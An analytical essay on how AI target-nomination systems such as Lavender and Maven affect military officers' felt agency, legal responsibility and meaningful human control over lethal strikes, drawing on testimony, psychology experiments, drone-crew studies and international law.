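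Tossell and colleagues did not measure agency or felt responsibility, but they asked the cadets to explain their second and third choices. The cadets rarely wrote that they were just following the adviser, and never in more than 8% of responses. After the first recommendation, many said that fewer people would die. After the second, more of them argued that civilians are innocent or that soldiers had accepted the risks of war. Some cadets with a robot adviser explicitly rejected trusting a computer's morals.

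These explanations came after the choices, so they may be partly rationalisations. But they suggest that a machine can influence people by giving them a reason that they then adopt. A cadet persuaded in this way could feel fully responsible for a decision that the machine had changed. In the Belgian pilot, by contrast, the cadets' sense of responsibility fell much more than the recommendations seem to have changed their choices. How responsible people feel is therefore a poor measure of how much a machine has influenced them.

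## What targeting personnel and drone crews report

One Israeli intelligence officer who approved bombings based on Lavender's recommendations has said that the machine made it easier. Another officer, who used similar software, described his use of it as a serious decision of his own. These accounts concern real killings, but the accounts are very few, and they don't show how much of the experience was due to the machine. Drone crews also kill from a distance, through a screen, and often report grief and remorse, so distance alone doesn't necessarily remove the sense of having killed someone.

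### The Lavender officers

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza and used AI to generate targets. The most striking remarks about approving those targets come from a single senior officer, whom the article calls B.

B. described the 20-second checks that a target was male. He said he did dozens of them every day, and that it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

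The 20 seconds was how long B. said he spent on a check, not a limit that someone had set. Some retellings have changed this meaning, including one in the London Review of Books, which said commanders "were given as little as twenty seconds" to sign off a bombing. Sixty such checks would take 20 minutes, so lack of time may not fully explain why the checks were so short. B. said that officers had checked more carefully at first and stopped doing so once they found that the system was usually right. Another officer thought it was a waste of manpower to verify a junior militant.

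B. said that after the check, permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the likely harm to civilians. But other officers told Abraham that for junior militants the army applied a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths, without weighing each case.

B. may not have been describing a reduced sense of agency. Just before he called the machine cold, he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added that everyone there, including him, had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He was describing a loss of agency only if he meant that he felt less like the killer. He may also have meant that he trusted the machine's judgement more than his own while he was grieving, or that it spared him a painful task.

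His remark about adding no value is closer to a judgement of agency, but it may simply have been accurate, because a check that only screens out women cannot remove men whom the software has marked by mistake.

A second officer gave a contrasting account. He worked with software that tracked marked people and alerted officers when they came home. One day, because the number of attacks had fallen, he added about 1,200 people to it, "totally of my own accord". He told Abraham, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made." Although software did the tracking and the air force did the bombing, he regarded the decision as his, perhaps because nobody had told him to make it. The words "in retrospect" suggest that it felt less serious at the time.

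B. acted on something much closer to an order. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. From then on, according to the officers, the army asked them to treat the system's output essentially as an order.

People also decided how many targets the system produced. B. said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when too few people scored highly enough, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate above 10%, because it added people who looked less like known militants. An officer who felt that the machine had made the choice would therefore have overlooked the commanders who set the threshold.

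### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejects this account. It insists that analysts examine each target independently, and it told Abraham that its software only assists officers. It told the Guardian that it directs strikes only towards military targets and military operatives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. According to The Washington Times (2024), the military also said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one.

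Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture that is hard to reconcile with the last claim. In it, the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, described a system that detects "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Perhaps the military distinguishes between scoring people and identifying them. The lecturer also stressed that humans make the decisions.

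The dispute over human review is harder to settle. The military's account of its rules and B.'s account of what he did may both be true, because a directive can require an independent examination even if officers in a hurry only listen to a voice for 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully assess such reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

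### Machine, tempo, orders or revenge?

If the officers told the truth, some people have approved machine-selected targets and felt that they contributed almost nothing. The testimony cannot show how common this is. Even if Abraham had picked six officers at random from everyone who used Lavender, and one had described the feeling, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 0.4% to 64%.

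The officers were not a random sample either. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham describes two types of source: whistleblowers who want the public to know what is happening, and people who speak openly because they think everything done in the war is justified. An officer who approved targets with mild unease has less reason to talk to a journalist than someone in either group. Whistleblowers may understate how much they decided, because this makes them seem less culpable, while people who are proud of the campaign may overstate their part in it.

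Testimony is even weaker evidence about causes, because Lavender came into use alongside several other things that could make killing easier. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that Israel had severely weakened its safeguards for civilians. Officers working under the looser rules without Lavender might have felt just as detached.

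Other intelligence veterans describe detachment and haste without attributing them to a particular program. David, a reservist, told the London Review of Books in 2024 that he volunteered after the October attack for a surveillance unit that soon became a targeting unit. He said that his commander wanted to show success and that the unit lowered its standards to find more targets. Some colleagues were shocked by the deaths but kept their moral feelings separate from their work, while others did not care. The article does not say that his unit used Lavender. David later signed an open letter refusing to serve any longer in the war.

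Alon, an intelligence analyst who returned to his old base two days after the attack, thought the army was determined to take revenge and that letting "the machines do it" was the simplest way to bomb hundreds of targets a day. If he is right, the army already wanted to kill and used the software to do it. Officers' readiness to approve strikes would then not be evidence that the software had weakened their sense of agency, though it could still have done so.

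A veteran named Avi made the remark that best fits the theory: "The technology always makes it feel like you are disconnected from violence." Avi was conscripted in 2000 and helped organise a letter of refusal in 2014. He was responding to reports about AI-generated kill lists, and the article does not describe him as having used one, so his comment is evidence about how intelligence work in general can feel.

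Interviews also record only people's judgements, often months after the event. B. might not have remembered how strong or weak his immediate feeling of agency was when he approved a target.

### Approving targets in the Iran campaign

Journalists covering the 2026 war in Iran have written much more about how quickly targets are approved than about how it feels to approve them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 13,000 targets had been struck after a month, an average of about 430 a day, or one every 200 seconds.

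The figure of 200 seconds per target doesn't measure how long an officer had to review each one, because many people can review targets at once and planners had presumably prepared much of the opening list before the war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the number of Maven users, according to a Pentagon official, though most of them probably don't approve strikes. Finding out how long an individual spent on a decision would require the software's logs or testimony like B.'s.

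AI's overall role in the campaign is fairly well established. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. How much human judgement remained is more contested. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

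These are outsiders' assessments of control, and operators could feel quite differently. The overseers of the simulated delivery drone felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, as long as they had at least two buttons to choose from.

#### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, but O'Connor writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. The school had once stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from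 the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list.

AI's role is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his opinion that a human made the final call, not the result of an inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, adds that some staff at the responsible command had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. The newsletter's headline goes further than the evidence, since officials involved in the unreleased review cited overreliance on AI alongside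 old intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Palantir, the company behind Maven, said it is not responsible for the underlying data.

CNN's sources gave a different explanation. They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Staff trusted the software too much if they wrongly expected it to catch the error, but if they carried on despite its warnings, they trusted it too little or cared more about speed. Both could have happened if the two reports concern different systems or people.

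Neither version shows what it felt like to approve the strike. Someone who carefully considered an old file that listed the site as a military compound could have felt entirely responsible and still bombed a school, while an officer who felt no agency could have approved a target that turned out to be lawful.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. This is an unusually clear example of a person ordering an attack after a machine found the target, but there is no account of whether the commander felt a reduced sense of agency.

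### Drone crews

Crews of armed drones often work thousands of miles from the people they kill, but distance and screens do not seem to be enough to remove their sense of having killed. In The New York Times Magazine in 2018, the journalist Eyal Press described a survey of 141 intelligence analysts and officers involved in remote combat. Three-quarters reported grief, remorse and sadness about killing, and for many these feelings lasted a month or more.

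Remorse is the most relevant of the three, because people usually feel it about something they have done, whereas they can grieve over a death they only witnessed. A figure that combines all three therefore cannot show how many of these people felt that they had killed someone themselves.

In a survey reported in 2014 by the US Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, 4.3% of 1,084 drone operators had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers compared this with rates of 10 to 18% among military personnel returning from deployment, and less than 1% in drone operators' medical records. Aircrew may hide symptoms from doctors because a diagnosis can stop them flying, so the records probably understate the problem. A 2013 study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed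 aircraft. The two groups had similar rates of mental health problems after adjustments for differences such as age and number of deployments.

These studies did not measure moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A drone operator who was never in danger could suffer from it without having PTSD. Rates of PTSD therefore don't show how much guilt drone crews feel.

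Individual accounts reveal more about ownership. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator in the US Air Force, told Der Spiegel in 2012 about guiding a missile onto a building in Afghanistan. Shortly before it hit, he saw what looked like a child walk around the corner. He asked the pilot beside him whether they had just killed a child. Bryant had not chosen the target and the pilot had fired the missile, yet he spoke of the killing as something they had done together. His account has the same weakness as B.'s, since few former operators speak publicly and those who do may be unusually troubled.

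Drone crews might keep a sense of ownership despite the distance because they may watch someone for hours or days before a strike and often see the bodies afterwards. A sensor operator keeps the laser on the target until the missile arrives, so their movements remain closely connected to the result. Crews are also in no danger, which makes it harder to regard a killing as self-defence.

B. had almost none of this. He listened to a voice for a few seconds, and the air force bombed the houses at five in the morning. Abraham's sources said that officers sometimes did not check whether the target was at home when the bomb fell. The research on drone crews is therefore evidence against the claim that distance always removes a sense of ownership, but it does not show that someone who briefly approves a name on a list will still feel ownership of the strike. An officer who uses Maven and watches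 the strike on a sensor feed may be somewhere between B. and the drone crews.

Strike planners are closer to such an officer than drone crews are, since others carry out their decisions. Israeli planners interviewed in Ynetnews' *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes* described the hostages' deaths as their greatest nightmare. One planner, Major R., said he passes recommendations upward, so a planner is not necessarily the person who decides. The phrase "our strikes" suggests that people can feel ownership of a killing even when they neither give the final approval nor fire the weapon. The planners might have felt less ownership, though, if the dead had not been hostages their own side was trying to rescue. It is also unclear what part AI played in the strikes.

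### How a field study could work

No published study appears to have measured the sense of agency in people whose job is to approve targets. The closest experiments tested cadets and officers in simulations. A study of serving targeting personnel could begin with a training exercise, because researchers cannot plant false target nominations in a real campaign.

The staff would use their normal software to review files from past operations where the truth about the target is now known. Some of the files would contain wrong nominations. For each target, the researchers would tell half the staff that software had nominated it and the other half that a colleague had. Since the file would otherwise be identical, any average difference between the two groups' responses would come from what they believed about the nomination's source.

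The researchers would also vary the time limit, for instance 20 seconds or three minutes, and the commander's instruction, which would be either to approve the list unless staff saw an obvious fault or to judge every target afresh. Combined with the two sources, this gives eight conditions. If ratings of agency fell for software nominations even when staff had three minutes and were told to judge every target afresh, neither haste nor orders could explain the drop. If ratings fell only when time was short, an army could address the problem by giving staff more time.

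After randomly selected decisions, participants would separately rate three statements: "I caused this strike", "This decision was mine" and "I am responsible for this strike". A tone would confirm each approval after a short delay, and participants would estimate the length of that delay. Each condition would need the same mixture of delays, to avoid the flaw in the Belgian pilot study. The software would record whether participants opened the underlying intelligence and whether they rejected the false nominations, so the researchers could see if a weaker sense of agency went with worse checking.

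The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a comparison within the same people, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

where SD is the standard deviation of the effect across people. In the 2021 brain-scanning study of coercion, it was 49 ms. If a software nomination lengthened interval estimates by 20 ms, about the size of the coercion effect in the online experiment, the study would need about 47 people. An effect of 10 ms would require 188, which may be more targeting staff than an army would release for an exercise.

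An exercise cannot reproduce grief, the desire for revenge or the knowledge that someone will die. A second part of the study could therefore give staff a short questionnaire at the end of real shifts. If an army introduced new targeting software to its units one at a time, in random order, researchers could compare units that had it with units still waiting for it. They could also ask staff whether they had recently lost a friend or relative, and how hard superiors had pressed them for targets.

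People will not admit that they barely looked at a target if their commander or a prosecutor might read the answer. Independent researchers would have to collect the questionnaires anonymously, which an army might refuse to allow. The researchers should also ask the same people again months later, since the officer who added 1,200 people to a tracking system realised only later how serious his decision had been.

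## Whether a weaker feeling of authorship changes responsibility or human control

Even if a field study found that officers felt less authorship over strikes suggested by software, they might be no less to blame for the deaths and no less in control of the strikes. The question of blame arose long before such software existed. Nazi defendants at the Nuremberg trials protested that they had only followed orders, and lawyers still argue about how much that should count.

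### "Only obeying orders"

Courts distrust the defence of "only obeying orders" because defendants have an obvious reason to offer it. The coercion experiments give some grounds for taking it more seriously. Participants perceived a longer gap between key press and tone when they acted under orders, even though they gained nothing by reporting longer intervals and most probably didn't know what their estimates would measure. Caspar and colleagues concluded in 2016 that people who offer this defence may be describing how the act felt at the time, rather than only giving an explanation afterwards.

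They wrote that society can still expect people to try to resist evil, and they did not conclude that obedience excuses anyone. In a passage that Smith (2016) quotes in *Milgram Revisited*, they added that society needs protection from harm whether or not the perpetrators experienced agency. They also suggested that the law could focus less on those who obey and more on those who give orders, to stop people from abusing a position that lets them coerce others.

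Haggard told Smith that laws also have to fit human cognitive capacity, which is why we hold people responsible for voluntary acts but not for a sneeze or a muscle spasm. But we excuse a sneeze because the person could not hold it back, not because it feels involuntary. Someone ordered to press a key can usually refuse. A weak feeling of agency would therefore reduce blame only if it came with a reduced ability to refuse.

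Excusing people solely because they felt less agency would also produce strange verdicts. Giving orders did not detectably shorten commanders' interval estimates, so commanders might claim the same excuse as their subordinates, leaving nobody to blame. Caspar and colleagues' introduction to their 2021 brain-scanning study gives the example of a worker whose manager tells them to neglect safety. Some participants in that study kept their sense of agency under orders and others did not. If blame depended on the feeling, two workers who obeyed the same instruction could deserve different punishments because their brains responded to it differently. A better reason to focus on people who give orders is that they choose the act and can call it off, however they feel about it.

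Oimann and Salatino (2025) argue that it is wrong to judge whether people are responsible solely by whether they feel responsible. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at his phone may feel that the collision just happened to him, but he is still to blame. Experiments can show how responsible a person feels and how readily outsiders blame him, but they cannot by themselves show who deserves the blame.

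### The law on superior orders

The main modern rule is Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. According to the text in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, someone who committed a crime on orders escapes responsibility only if all three of these conditions hold:

- They had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior.
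- They did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

None of the conditions concerns how the act felt. Ceccaroni (2026) interprets the article as excusing subordinates who make an understandable error because they lack the powers needed to recognise the crime.

*Guidance orders, coercive orders* (Vallini, 2026) gives psychology a larger role. Armies train soldiers to obey at once, and often give them neither the time nor the procedures to question an order. Vallini calls the result "instinctive obedience" and regards it as the basis of a limited defence, which can excuse the soldier but never justify the act. Soldiers who know that the act is criminal cannot use this defence, because that knowledge gives them a strong reason to resist. Duress is a separate defence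 for people who face serious and unlawful harm, such as death, if they refuse. Fear of ordinary military punishment is not enough.

Even on Vallini's account, feeling passive does not excuse the soldier. He could be excused even if he felt like the full author of the act, but not if he knew that he was murdering prisoners, even if he felt no authorship.

An officer who approved a wrong AI target nomination could not rely on Article 33 merely because software recommended the target, since software is neither a government nor a superior. The officer might instead plead a mistake of fact, having believed that a civilian was a fighter. If superiors had ordered officers to adopt the machine's list, as Abraham's sources said, the officer could cite that order. But the International Committee of the Red Cross teaches soldiers that carrying out an illegal order is a war crime if they knew, or could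 reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it illegal.

In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, the lawyer Fin-Jasper Langmack discusses the International Criminal Court's first treatment of superior orders, in three pages of an 822-page judgment. The judges held that the defence covers people who commit a crime but not those who assist or contribute to it. Langmack objects that someone in a distant command centre may find it even harder to tell whether an order is lawful. If later judges follow this ruling, an officer charged with contributing to an unlawful strike could not use the defence.

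### From a longer interval to weaker control

Orders could still reduce blame if they weakened people's ability to refuse. In *Obedience and control*, Brigaglia (2026) examines whether the coercion experiments support this, distinguishing voluntary control (doing what one intends) from deliberative control (deciding what to do by weighing the reasons oneself). Many of Milgram's participants protested, showed distress and had to force themselves to continue. They had voluntary control, because they operated the switches on purpose, but they no longer seemed to be acting on their own judgement. Because Milgram did not threaten them, Brigaglia prefers to say that these experiments study "obedience" rather than "coercion".

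Brigaglia finds two conclusions in the work of Caspar and colleagues. They state openly that obedience reduces the sense of agency. They only imply that it also makes people less able to resist, though without this the experiments would reveal little about the dangers of obedience. Brigaglia reconstructs the link between the two as follows:

1. Orders weaken intentional binding.
2. Binding helps the brain to recognise an action and its effect as under the person's voluntary control.
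3. Without this recognition, people find it harder to check the action against their values and stop it.
4. They therefore become more likely to carry out orders they would otherwise reject.

Every step is open to doubt. The first two depend on the disputed assumption that interval estimates measure agency.

The order of events is also a problem for the idea that weaker binding reduces control. Participants estimate the gap between pressing a key and hearing a tone, so whatever they experience during it comes too late to help them decide against pressing the key. That experience might affect their next decision. Obedience might also put people in a lasting state that weakens both their judgement before the keypress and their binding after it, but then weaker binding would be a symptom of lost control rather than its cause.

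People's behaviour doesn't clearly support the argument either. If short estimates indicated the kind of control people need to resist, refusals should have been associated with shorter estimates. They were not in the 2018 experiment with commanders or in the 2025 study of cadets and civilians. The one correlation among the cadets that points the other way may partly be an artefact.

Brigaglia does not think the findings justify a general excuse, because something can be harder without being impossible or even unreasonable to demand. The findings might instead help to identify cases in which an order compromised someone's deliberative control so badly that the person deserves a lighter sentence. Interval estimates probably could not do this, because nobody can measure binding for a past act and we can infer little about one defendant from an average. Suppose the average coercion effect is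 20 ms, as in the online experiment, with the standard deviation of 49 ms from the 2021 study. If the effect is normally distributed, about a third of people would show no weakening of binding, or even a strengthening.

People can also obey without losing control. Brigaglia describes work by Alex Haslam, Stephen Reicher and colleagues, who argue that many people commit atrocities because they have adopted a leader's values, not because they have surrendered their will. An intelligence officer who wanted revenge and welcomed a long list of targets would fit their account better than Milgram's.

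Brigaglia's account of good obedience may be the part of the analysis most useful for understanding target nominations. Armies need soldiers to act quickly, so they cannot expect them to deliberate over every order. The ideal soldier carries out normal orders promptly but notices suspicious ones and stops to examine them. By this standard, an officer who approves most nominations within seconds can still be acting responsibly if the officer can recognise the ones that need a closer look. B.'s check for a male voice did not allow this.

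### Command responsibility for a machine

An officer's superiors may also be responsible for a wrongful strike. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had actual control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Oimann and Salatino ask whether this doctrine could extend to autonomous weapons by treating the machine as the subordinate. The doctrine might then close what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine cannot deserve blame and the people involved had too little control or knowledge to deserve it.

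Oimann and Salatino consider the idea sound in theory and give three reasons from psychology. First, people readily treat machines as comrades. US soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, gave them battlefield promotions and mourned them. Second, people hold commanders responsible for what machines do. In an experiment by Kneer and Christen, German and American participants blamed a commander more for a war crime by an autonomous system than for one by a human pilot, while Japanese participants blamed the commander equally in both cases. Third, assistance had no detectable effect on binding in the Belgian drone task, which Oimann and Salatino take as a sign that a commander's sense of agency would remain intact.

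They expect problems in practice because research on human hierarchies suggests that commanders, like their subordinates, feel less agency than people who act alone. A commander who feels little agency might supervise a machine badly. Commanders might also delegate more to machines because machines are convenient scapegoats. In Kneer and Christen's experiment, participants blamed the commander of a robot less than they would have blamed a human pilot, so some of the pilot's blame seemed to have disappeared.

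The evidence on both sides is weaker than this suggests, since neither the drone task nor the 2018 experiments established what happens to a commander's sense of agency. The missing blame is a problem only if the total amount of blame should stay the same when a machine replaces a pilot. Oimann and Salatino cite Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who see no good reason to assume that it should. For example, nobody may be to blame when a landslide kills someone, and that doesn't mean any blame is missing.

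However, Oimann and Salatino's main conclusion does not depend on this evidence. They argue that commanders can be responsible without feeling responsible, and that control and knowledge matter instead. Their example is the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. A military commission sentenced him to death for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although prosecutors presented no evidence that he had ordered or known about the atrocities. The verdict was controversial because he may have lacked control and knowledge, not because of how he felt.

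With target nominations, the law may not need to treat the software as a subordinate, because the commander's human subordinates approve the targets. A commander who knows that a tenth of the nominations are wrong, and that officers spend 20 seconds on each, has reason to expect wrongful approvals. Those approvals may or may not be crimes, but the commander could not plead ignorance of the risk. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose adapting both command responsibility and the rules on accessories to a crime. One difficulty, raised on the Australian Army's professional website The Cove, is that commanders must answer for recommendations from systems they did not build. They may have no reason to know of a flaw that the developer failed to disclose.

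### Agency shared between people and machines

Command responsibility assumes that we can tell the person's contribution from the machine's, but Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that we often can't. Bode uses "agency" to mean the capacity to make choices and act, not the feeling of doing so. When an officer works with targeting software, this capacity is distributed between them and arises from their interaction. The software lets the officer search far more data than anyone could read, but it also shapes what the officer sees, and its output may lack the context needed to understand people's behaviour.

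Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum according to how much agency they leave to the human or the machine. Time pressure, too much data and a tendency to trust automated output can all move an arrangement towards the machine's end. The person who gives final approval may then have little real influence on the decision, but others will still regard that person as the decision-maker. Bode calls this person a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

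Bode wants armed forces to work out where each of their practices falls on the spectrum, and suggests that a shift towards the machine is more of a problem in target nomination than in data processing. The brief does not explain how to measure this. One possible starting point is the difference that human review makes:

contribution of review = P(reject | wrong nomination) − P(reject | right nomination)

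In a hypothetical case, if officers rejected 30% of the software's wrong nominations and 5% of its right ones, the score would be 0.25. If they rejected 5% of both, the score would be zero, because their rejections would be unrelated to whether the software was right. They could score zero even if every decision felt like their own. An exercise with planted errors could measure these rates, but only for the final check. People also influence the outcome when they choose the data or set the threshold for a nomination.

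Armed forces have little obligation to do any of this. According to *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025), international initiatives on military AI have produced overlapping lists of non-binding principles.

### Owning the decision

A machine's influence on a decision does not automatically make the human less responsible. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that responsibility follows authority, so commanders remain responsible for force they authorise, however much of the work a machine has done. Filler compares them to a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another. She still loses her command, because it was her job to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. This is a good reason to remove a commander who let careless approvals become routine, but it doesn't show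 that the commander deserves criminal punishment, which usually requires more than having been in charge.

Filler's main worry is that commanders will use machine output as "moral insulation". Targeting software divides a killing into small steps, such as collecting data, classifying an object and calculating a confidence score. Everyone involved can then see their own part as technical, and the commander can think the system certified the risk. Filler calls this a "moral car wash". The commander is as responsible as before but no longer feels it, and Filler believes guilt and hesitation help restrain violence.

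Filler does not oppose military AI, and argues that a commander who refuses to use a system that would spare civilians may also be doing wrong. Filler thinks commanders should exercise control early, by testing systems, limiting what the systems may do and learning when they fail, rather than through a last-second chance to stop an attack. On this view, a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable should not delegate lethal action to it.

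The claim that guilt restrains violence is plausible, and it fits the finding that volunteers who felt worse about giving shocks refused more orders. But fear of guilt could also push an officer to rely on a machine. If the important choices are made before anyone presses "approve", it would be a mistake to concentrate the sense of ownership on the person who presses it. By Filler's principle, the commander who lowers the threshold for nominations should own the resulting errors at least as much as the officer who confirms the names.

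### Does human control require a feeling of authorship?

Many governments and campaigners demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, meaning that people should keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for the use of force. The usual definitions do not mention feelings. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines this control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system, can intervene, and has enough time to understand the information. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) links moral responsibility to rational control over the process that leads to an action, which does not require a human to operate the system constantly.

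*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) goes further and argues that people can control a weapon that attacks without human input at the time, provided they set suitable limits beforehand. The weapon then extends their will, whereas other systems take over decisions that people should have made. This distinction also applies to nominations. Software that applies criteria a commander has chosen and understands may extend the commander's will, but an officer who approves names without knowing how they got onto the list seems to be handing over the decision.

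The argument for adding felt agency to these definitions is that people who lack it may not use the control they have. *Only giving orders?* describes the experience of responsibility as a core part of what makes people behave responsibly. An officer who feels that a strike is their own decision may check the underlying intelligence, ask for another review or refuse, while one who feels they are only approving it may not bother. Johnson, in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, similarly warns that people who rely too heavily on decision-support software may lose some of their capacity for moral judgement.

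This is a good reason to care about the feeling of authorship, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. No experiment has shown that strengthening people's sense of agency, while leaving everything else unchanged, makes them reject more wrong targets.

Treating the feeling of authorship as a requirement would also be risky, because designers can produce it without giving anyone more control, for instance with a colour change or a choice of useless options. According to *Don't blame me*, moral responsibility typically requires that the person's action contributed to the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. An interface could make an officer feel responsible even if neither condition were met.

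That would be unfair as well as ineffective. An officer who checked a file carefully but could not have discovered that it was out of date could spend years feeling guilty about a strike they had little power to prevent. An army that encouraged this guilt in junior staff might also find it easier to overlook the superiors who set the pace and the rules. The officer would become a moral crumple zone, blamed by themselves as well as by everyone else.

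If human control required officers to feel like the authors of a strike, it would also depend on who was on duty. Two officers could have the same information, time and freedom to reject a target, but only one might feel like the author. It would be odd to say that strikes were under human control during one officer's shift but not the other's. A zealot who felt proud of every killing would also meet the requirement easily.

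A sense of agency therefore seems to be something that may help people exercise control, rather than part of control itself. If officers have the time, information and freedom to reject targets but still feel that they add nothing, an army has reason to try to strengthen their sense of agency. If they lack those things, the feeling is accurate, and the army should change the job before trying to strengthen their sense of agency.
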